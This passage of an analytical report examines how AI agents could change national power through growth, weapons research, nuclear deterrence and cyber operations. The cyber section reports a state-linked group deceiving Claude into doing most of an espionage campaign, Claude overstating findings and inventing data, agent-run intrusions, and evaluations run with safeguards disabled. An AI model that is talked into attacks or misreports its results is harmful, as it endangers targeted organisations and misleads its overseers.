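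If only one of two rivals got the gain, an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would make its economy 2 percent larger and raise its score on Beckley's measure by 4 percent. An extra 1.1 points a year would make its economy 12 percent larger and raise its score by about 24 percent. Few governments would notice a 4 percent shift over ten years. A 24 percent shift is more serious, though it would not by itself close the gap between China and the United States.

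Almost all of this evidence comes from models that are now months or years old. It is useful for judging how slowly firms adopt AI, but it is a poor basis for estimating what the latest agents could do for a firm that had reorganised around them.

### Ding's argument that adoption decides which powers rise

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adopting technology, rather than inventing it, has decided which great powers rise. He challenges the "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country pulls ahead by dominating a few new industries. In Ding's account, as Wellisz (2024) summarises it for the IMF in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, long-run growth depends on how broadly a country uses general-purpose technologies. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have uses in most industries and prompt further inventions.

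In Ding's account, a new general-purpose technology does little for productivity for decades because each industry has to adapt it to its own work. This adaptation takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. Countries whose schools and training systems produce those engineers spread the technology faster, and productivity rises across the whole economy. Ding calls these schools and training systems "skill infrastructure".

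The leading sector theory predicts the wrong outcome for Japan's challenge to the United States. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms used computers in far more kinds of work, and the United States had a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists. American productivity surged in the 1990s, and Japan fell behind.

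In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), several scholars challenged Ding's book. David Kang offered a simpler explanation for why Japan did not match the United States economically. Japan had far fewer people, so it would have needed a much higher GDP per head. Ding replied that population is a poor measure of power, and that Japan had come close. In the early 1990s its GDP was 71 percent of the American figure, and its GDP per head peaked at about 85 percent. Kang's objection still has some force, since a country with half the people needs twice the productivity to have an equal economy. It would have less force if a country could add labour by building data centres to run AI agents.

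The main objection comes from Daniel Drezner, who argued that the theory works only in hindsight. Analysts can say that electricity was a general-purpose technology because they know how it turned out, but a government choosing where to invest today lacks that knowledge. The long delay makes this worse, because a country's rise or decline would begin decades before anyone could see it. Ding answered that researchers can spot such technologies early, for instance by counting how many fields of technology use their vocabulary in patents. This part of the objection is fairly weak for AI, because Carollo and colleagues judge that AI already appears to have all the features of a general-purpose technology.

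The delay is harder to assess. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked in the roundtable whether AI might be different because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. An agent can write some of the software that connects it to a firm's records, while electric motors could not help redesign factories to use them. If agents do much of this work, a country will need fewer engineers to spread them, and Ding's skill infrastructure will matter less. Agents still need skilled supervisors, so his argument probably holds for at least the next few years.

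Ding concluded in the roundtable that the United States was well placed to win the race to spread AI because of its skills base. In a December 2024 interview for EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he described China as still a fast follower. The best Chinese models have since come within months of the American ones, but by his theory this should matter less than how Chinese firms use them.

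### Adoption by country and China's AI Plus plan

China's government seems to share Ding's view of what matters. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on deployment at scale. China's AI Plus plan, published in August 2025, aims for 70 percent "penetration" of agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It also aims to raise industrial productivity and offset the effects of an ageing population.

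It isn't clear what China's 70 percent target measures, as the Azerbaijani news site Minval notes in its summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. It could be the share of people who own a device with built-in AI, the share of firms with at least one agent, or the share of work that agents do. Because the target combines agents with smart devices, China might get much of the way there as people replace their phones, which would do almost nothing for productivity. Another target, 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, presumably counts products, each of which could run as a single copy or as a million.

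Victor Seow, a historian in the roundtable on Ding's book, asked who decides what counts as successful uptake, and by whose measures. Local officials who must meet a 70 percent target have a reason to count uptake generously.

Figures from other countries have similar problems. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes the best attempt to compare countries, in which researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Australia's Macquarie University asked nearly 6,000 executives the same questions. Blit thinks Canadian businesses are adopting AI more slowly than American ones, according to Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP*.

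| Country | What the figure counts | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Industrial firms that had deployed specialised models or agents | Nearly half | Mid-2025 | IDC estimate, in Minval |
| Four countries surveyed together | Businesses that use AI | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 | American Action Forum |
| United States | Surveyed firms that had invested in AI | More than half | Published March 2026 | Baslandze and colleagues |
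| Canada | People who use AI more than once a week | 41% | First half of 2026 | Global News |

These figures cannot be used to rank the countries. China's covers only industry and is more than a year old, and Canada's counts people instead of firms. The four-country survey counts a business as an AI user whether one employee asks a chatbot for help with letters or agents run its whole accounts department. A useful comparison would measure how much agent work firms buy per employee, but governments do not seem to publish that figure.

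China has a clear lead in physical automation. Its factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported by Minval. This lead could matter a great deal if physical tasks are the weak links, because cheap design and planning are worth more to a country that can also automate production. JPMorganChase leaves open whether AI will do more for manufacturing economies or for service economies. The American evidence points to services for now. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected the largest gains in finance and other highly skilled services, while American manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter.

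### Small states, ageing states and the owners of agents

Agents could in principle help small countries most. Suppose a country with 5 million workers and another with 100 million each acquire 5 million worker-years of agent labour. In Sytsma's formula, with capital fixed, output rises by 62 percent in the small country and about 3.5 percent in the large one. If the two countries started out equally productive, the large economy would go from twenty times the size of the small one to about thirteen times.

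The small country would struggle to use so many agents, though. If every ten hours of agent work needed one hour of supervision, as in the earlier example, the country would need 500,000 supervisors, a tenth of its workforce. A large rival could also buy more agents, and if the rival had as many per worker as the small country, the ratio would return to twenty.

Whether ageing countries gain from agents also depends on the elasticity of substitution between agents and people. If agents are good substitutes, a country that loses a fifth of its workers can replace them with the same amount of agent labour and produce as much as before. Such a country would gain more from agents than one with plenty of young workers, who would compete with agents for jobs. But if the elasticity is 0.5, a country cannot produce more than twice what its people contribute, however many agents it has, so losing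 a fifth of its workers lowers its maximum output by a fifth. Also, much of the extra work in an ageing society is physical care, which agents on a computer cannot do.

An ageing workforce might make AI adoption politically easier. JPMorganChase reports two Chinese rulings that employers cannot lay off staff because of AI. Rules like this slow the gains from AI in a country with a growing workforce, but where many workers are retiring, firms can shrink without dismissing anyone.

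The income from agents may not stay in the country that uses them. Sytsma's model assumes competitive markets and leaves out trade in AI services, but its production function can still illustrate the problem. Suppose a country doubles its effective labour by renting agents from a foreign supplier, which charges for each agent the value of what the last one adds. The rent goes abroad, so the country's income rises by less than its output.

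| Income, with original output = 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 70 | 56.9 |
| Owners of domestic capital | 30 | 48.7 |
| Foreign supplier of agents | 0 | 56.9 |
| Total output | 100 | 162.5 |
| Income that stays in the country | 100 | 105.6 |

Output rises by 62 percent, from 100 to 162, but the country's own income rises by less than 6 percent and its workers earn less than before. If competition cut the price of agents to a tenth of that level, and the country used the same number of agents, about 157 of the 162 would stay at home. Countries that mostly use agents therefore have a strong interest in competition among suppliers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to that competition.

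Suppliers' home countries don't keep all the gains either. Furman's estimate for the United States is small because so much data centre spending goes to foreign equipment makers. Canada, which imports 75 percent of its AI equipment, has had no net increase in GDP from AI investment so far, according to a Royal Bank of Canada analysis reported by Global News.

AI doesn't have to lower wages within a country. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a form of capital and finds that it raises wages if buildings and ordinary machines can substitute for labour easily enough. Under the paper's main assumption about how well AI replaces people, this elasticity of substitution has to be above about 0.67. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, which would imply falling wages.

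American workers' share of output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. AI is probably not the main cause, since the share had been declining for years before agents existed. But a government that relies on taxing wages would find it harder to use growth from agents to pay for ships or schools, unless it also taxed the owners of the agents.

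## Scientific research, weapons development and the nuclear balance

Research can shift a military balance faster than economic growth, which usually takes decades, because one discovery can expose weapons that a rival spent a generation building. AI agents could speed up this research and make it easier to hide, since much of the work would happen inside data centres.

### Research that rivals cannot see

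A state that recruits thousands of physicists or fires test missiles gives its rivals some warning, but research by AI agents leaves fewer traces. Pruet and colleagues point out that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to detect an advance made inside a small data centre, so it might learn of the advance only when the resulting weapon appeared.

In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the company used 10,000 agents. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours, or 440 working years. In the earlier worked example the United States could run five million agents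 at once, so this effort would have taken up 0.2 percent of them, too few for a rival watching the data centres by satellite to notice.

OpenAI also kept a later result private. Its announcement, quoted in the sceptical blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, says that its models produced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory on 9 September. The company told the public 47 days later, after a computer had checked the proof. A government with a military discovery would have reason to wait much longer. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet, and kept it secret for years before outsiders described it.

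Secrecy also depends on who owns the computers. The Axios article *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished work on Navier–Stokes, which raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. A weapons laboratory that rented its agents from a foreign company would have to consider whether its own secrets were safe.

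### The submarine example

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Ten years at that pace would bring a century of progress, so in 2040 the science would reach the level planners had expected in 2130. The United States is now building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, undersea sensing would, by the paper's reckoning, already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of their service, around 2080.

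The arithmetic works for any speed-up that starts in 2030:

level of science reached = 2030 + speed-up × (actual year − 2030)

| Speed-up | Level reached in 2040 | Year when science reaches the 2080 level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2080 |
| 2 times | 2050 | 2055 |
| 5 times | 2080 | 2040 |
| 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |

Even a doubling would be a serious problem for the navy, because its submarines would face the sensing science of 2080 in 2055.

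Speeding up a whole research project tenfold is much harder than speeding up the agents' part of it tenfold. If theory, design and data analysis took up half of a ten-year project to develop a sensor, and building prototypes and testing them at sea took up the rest, agents that did the first half ten times faster would cut the total to five and a half years. The project would be only about 1.8 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would also require building and testing the prototypes ten times faster.

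Better magnetic detectors might make submarines easier to find, because a submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) make extremely sensitive detectors, but they work only when very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. A superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make large networks of detectors more practical. Pruet and colleagues reported in February that AI was showing promise in the search for such materials, without any confirmed breakthrough. An agent can propose a material, but a laboratory has to make and measure it, which would cause delays.

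### What agents have achieved in research

The most impressive results so far are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a program can check the answer. In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a foundation of computer science for 25 years. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, and held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with *n*. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, an OpenAI model found a faster method on 16 October, and the proof-checking language Lean verified it the next day. Anthropic's models also refuted the hypothesis. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's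 biggest assumptions*.

The refutation does not make hard problems easy. For example, an algorithm taking 2^(*n* ÷ log₂ *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 1,000 variables it would still need about 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could perform.

Quantum Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists as a mathematically well-defined object in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the mass gap, remains open. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long, that the Lean version is about a million lines, and that a committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November. The physicist Edward Witten called the proof a very important milestone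 but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

The proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no such path for the mass gap. If he is right, agents may help first with military projects that experts already know how to pursue but never had enough people or money to complete.

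Some observers doubt that AI will speed up science as a whole. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* argues that the number of papers published has grown enormously while progress has stayed constant or slowed, and that AI will probably widen the gap. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers but that the range of topics studied has shrunk by nearly 5 percent. Most of those papers predate today's agents. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* argues the opposite, that agents remove the limit on the number of researchers. That argument is strong for mathematics but much weaker for fields in which researchers already wait for laboratory time, because more ideas would only lengthen the wait.

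Agents are also bad at choosing questions. Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce work that had taken the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz weeks to code, according to NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*. But when Claude built a precise ecological model, experts thought it unremarkable until a specialist reframed the question. This weakness probably matters less in military research, where a ministry often knows exactly what it wants to find out, such as where a rival's submarines are.

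### Data centres, laboratories and factories

AI agents can complete a proof entirely on computers, but developing most weapons also requires physical tests. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences group, 54 percent saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents and only 1 percent in the "wet lab", where people handle real samples. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports those figures and also describes companies building laboratories that robots can run around the clock. Such laboratories could ease the bottleneck in biology, but robots can do little to shorten a sea trial.

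| Military aim | Work that agents could finish in a data centre | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking codes | Finding a flaw in a cipher and writing the attack | Intercepting messages and, for some attacks, building a quantum computer |
| Finding mobile missile launchers | Software that searches images and signals | Operating satellites and the weapons to strike in time |
| Finding submarines | Sensor designs and software that filters out noise | Making materials, testing at sea, deploying sensors across oceans |
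| Missile defence | Interceptor designs and simulations | Flight tests, mass production, launches into space |

The United States, Russia and China have the full range of facilities, from weapons laboratories and missile ranges to submarine yards and space launchers. France and India have smaller versions of these. Britain builds its own missile submarines but arms them with American missiles. Germany, Japan and South Korea have excellent factories and laboratories but no nuclear forces. A small state that rents AI agents might find a flaw in a rival's cipher, but it could not put thousands of interceptors into orbit.

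The United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research in 2016, according to Pruet and colleagues. That was more than seven times the total for all the other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. The OECD comparison leaves out China and Russia, so it shows an American lead over allies more than over rivals. China's lead in factory robots would help it turn designs into weapons quickly.

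### How second-strike capability could weaken

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy attacks first. As long as both sides have it, a first strike would be suicidal. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares war between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can prevail. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

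If a nuclear rival keeps its second-strike capability, even huge economic gains from AI agents would give a state little power over that rival's vital interests. In an interview with the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to undermine that capability. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived a first strike.

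Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines underwater. The US Navy has held a temporary advantage before. It tracked Soviet submarines quite well for parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, though never well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

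Mobile launchers, trucks that carry nuclear missiles, are a more promising target for AI. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, so better software could shrink the area an attacker would have to bomb. But a defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving the launchers faster.

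Missile defence has to track objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about 30 minutes. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would need good data about decoys, which rivals would hide or falsify. A rival could also avoid the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's territory.

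Disabling the launch networks might not prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which they open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if it detected the destruction of the national command.

An enemy that breaks a state's codes could send false messages or misread a crisis. On 30 November Anthropic published a method, found by its unreleased Claude models, for attacking the mathematics behind two American encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. At the key sizes in actual use, the attack is far slower than existing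 ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. But a group of cryptographers that reviewed the method expects improvements soon and recommends combining ciphers built on different mathematics. Governments have to act early because an enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the encryption. For launch orders, Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes, which contain no mathematical pattern for an AI to find.

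### The odds and cost of a disarming strike

Fearon's main reply to those who expect AI to end deterrence is that nobody could test a disarming strike. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and all the important ones would have to work the first time. If the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each target, its chance of destroying them all is that probability raised to the power of the number of targets, so it falls with each target added.

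| Chance of destroying each target | All of 10 targets | All of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. A flaw in one detection method could hide several submarines at once, so real failures would not be independent. The attacker also would not know the percentages in the left-hand column. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons.

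Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, not physics, has prevented disarming strikes, and that a large AI lead could remove this barrier by the mid-2030s. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to counter a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender is at a disadvantage. If AI agents cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's costs stayed the same, the advantage would shift to the defender. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines.

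Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller saving. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and making and launching their products 31 to 51 percent. If agents did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million, several times as much as the missile. Parts should get cheaper too, because most of the price of a specialised component is engineering and testing. But a tenfold saving would also require much cheaper manufacturing, and Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on better robots.

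Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If the cost fell tenfold, that shield would cost $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford. A shield that could stop Russia's missiles would cost far more, and Russia could add missiles and decoys while the United States was building it.

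Fearon and Pimpale both emphasise the role of the defence industry, but they disagree about whether the defender would have time to respond. Fearon thinks the greatest military effect of advanced AI may be a far more efficient defence industry, because ideas have to pass through engineering, production and training before they become forces. Pimpale's forecast depends on such an industry. Hiding a launcher takes far less time than building a fleet of satellites, which supports Fearon's view that the defender would have time. His case is weakest where better software can make use of existing sensors.

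China is the most exposed to better software for finding mobile missile launchers. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, its missile submarines are a hundred times noisier than American and Russian ones, and its bombers cannot yet threaten the United States, so its deterrent depends heavily on mobile missiles. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so such software would matter little to it, but a breakthrough in undersea sensing could put its whole arsenal at risk. The United States has silos and bombers as well as submarines, so no single discovery would disarm it.

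According to a 2018 RAND report described by Government Executive (2018), even a modest AI improvement in a state's ability to combine data about enemy missiles might badly damage the other side's sense of security. China, for example, could not easily find out how well American software tracked its launchers, so it would have reason to build more launchers before anyone had shown that the software worked.

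## Cyber operations

In cyber operations, states break into computer networks to steal secrets, disrupt services or gain lasting access to systems they might want to sabotage in a war. Attackers can do nearly all of the work on a computer, can try again after most failures, and need only one way in. A disarming nuclear strike is much harder because it needs physical weapons and has to work the first time against every target.

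### Why agents can replace scarce specialists

Skilled hackers take years to train, and even a rich state has few of them. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that this scarcity used to protect most organisations, because skilled attackers concentrated on the most valuable targets and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine a small supplier's forgotten website as closely as a person would once have examined a defence ministry's.

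Cyberattacks suit AI agents because the agents can check much of their own work. An agent can tell whether a stolen password works by trying to log in, for example, so a person need not judge every step. Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails. An agent that succeeded one time in ten would be too unreliable for most jobs, but an attacker who used it against 200 organisations would expect to get into 20 of them.

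### State campaigns run by agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had deceived Anthropic's Claude model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

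| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Nearly all |
| Surveying targets and looking for weaknesses | Nearly all | General direction |
| Breaking in | Prepared and carried out the attack | Approved it first |
| Reaching more of the network | Most of the work | Approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting information | Copied data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
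| Keeping records | All | None |

In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. At a combined 7 to 30 minutes of human time per break-in, one operator could in theory approve 16 to 68 break-ins in an eight-hour day.

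The real saving would be lower because Claude was often wrong. Anthropic found that it "frequently overstated findings" and occasionally made up data. Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check whatever it reported. Anthropic gave no error rate, so it is unknown how much this checking reduced the saving. The 80 to 90 percent figure is also less certain than it looks, because Anthropic inferred it partly from the pace and volume of requests. It measures activity, so the few decisions that people made may have mattered more than their share suggests.

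By October 2026 the scale was much larger. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's findings on Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. Over 11 days the group used agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. The agents ran mostly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and a human operator gave instructions at decision points.

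CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) puts the figure at about 140, including targets where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. The success rate could therefore be from 4 to 70 percent. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, said the agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing.

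Microsoft found that other Chinese-linked and North Korean-linked groups have used the same attack software, an open-source framework called ARTEX (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). Criminals can also get the software. CrowdStrike thought that one person in China, with no confirmed link to the state, was probably behind attacks on South Korean financial institutions (iTnews, *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*). States have lost some of their advantage over small groups, which could never have hired teams of hackers.

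After responding to "numerous" incidents in federal agencies and critical infrastructure, the American cyber agency CISA concluded that AI agents have sped up familiar methods of attack without creating new ones (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). Rohit Nambiar, a Google analyst quoted by iTnews, saw no evidence that anyone was yet hacking without human involvement.

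### What British tests have measured

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. Like METR, it measures time horizons, but it uses tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and it requires an 80 percent success rate instead of 50. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

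The exact pace is uncertain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models succeeded at these so often that the test could barely measure their abilities. AISI also timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest.

AISI's simulated networks are harder because a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI announced the newest one, Zero Energy, on 1 December, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives its run counts.

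| Simulated network | What makes it hard | Completed attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps through a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | AISI, spring 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | No model had solved it before | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 | AISI, spring 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security and no deliberately planted route in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none | Mathur, December 2026 |

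The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a cybersecurity test called Zero Energy, and a model solved it on its first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That cost is probably less than a day's pay for a skilled human tester. The older GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

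The Zero Energy test was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Nobody was watching the simulated network or responding to the attack, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. But Zero Energy had none of the neglected old systems that make many real organisations easy to enter. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or a human guide might improve the results. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, but he says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

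More computing makes a given model a better attacker. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the computing used, with no sign of levelling off, so going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brings about the same gain as going from 1 million to 10 million. A state with ten times its rival's computing would therefore have a modest advantage on any one target, but it could attack ten times as many targets at once. A better model can bring a much larger gain on a single target, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests.

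### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of some web servers without logging in. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that the researchers used AI models, but a person decided where to look. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI.

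Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but had not seen it as urgent. Experts had judged some of the flaws too complex to exploit. A Wiz researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* said that no attacker could use the bug, "at least, not a human one." Any state or company that had prioritized fixes by how much skill an attacker would need now had to reconsider those decisions.

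PHP's developers had planned a coordinated release of the fix, but word leaked two days early, and they rushed it out on 21 October. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the patch. Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes and millions soon after. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts four days before the announcement, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, so somebody probably already knew about the flaws. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

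About three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the danger had been exaggerated. The flaws were harder to exploit on a live website than to demonstrate, and the damage came mainly from the shutdowns. That assessment may be premature, because victims often discover a break-in weeks or months afterwards, and many servers will never receive the patch. The case is stronger evidence that AI can make old flaws dangerous than that attackers will always exploit them before defenders can patch them.

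### Whether agents favour attack or defence

Those who think agents favour the attacker point to scale. A defender has to protect every system, while a spy may be satisfied with access to any one of them. If each of 100 government bodies independently has a 5 percent chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 99.4 percent. The advantage is smaller when the attacker needs a particular secret, because breaking into a fisheries agency does not in itself give access to the defence minister's mail. The breach may still help, since attackers can use a weak organisation to reach a stronger one that trusts it.

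Those who think agents favour the defender reply that defenders have their own source code and can search it for flaws before anyone attacks. AISI tried this on a copy of its own systems with several leading models, and every model found flaws worth fixing. Defenders may also get the strongest models before most attackers do, because open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks when AISI measured the gap. Calif did its PHP work under an OpenAI programme that gives researchers AI tools for defensive work.

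A flaw that a defender has found is still dangerous until somebody repairs it on each machine. Suppose an "opening" means one flaw on one machine. If defenders find a certain share of the flaws first, and a certain share of machines get the fixes in time, then

openings left = 1 − (share of flaws found first × share of machines patched in time)

| Flaws found first | Machines patched in time | Openings left |
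|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 27% | 76% |
| 100% | 27% | 73% |

The 27 percent comes from the PHP case, in which 73 percent of installations ran versions that no longer had active support. Some of those still received fixes, so the true position was better than the figure in the table. Even so, a country with systems this old would gain almost nothing from a better model for finding flaws, and far more from replacing the systems.

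Defenders already have little time to patch. In 88 percent of the cases CrowdStrike studied from the first half of 2026, attackers who exploited a publicly disclosed flaw did so within 48 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten the interval further. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they cannot be monitored or patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

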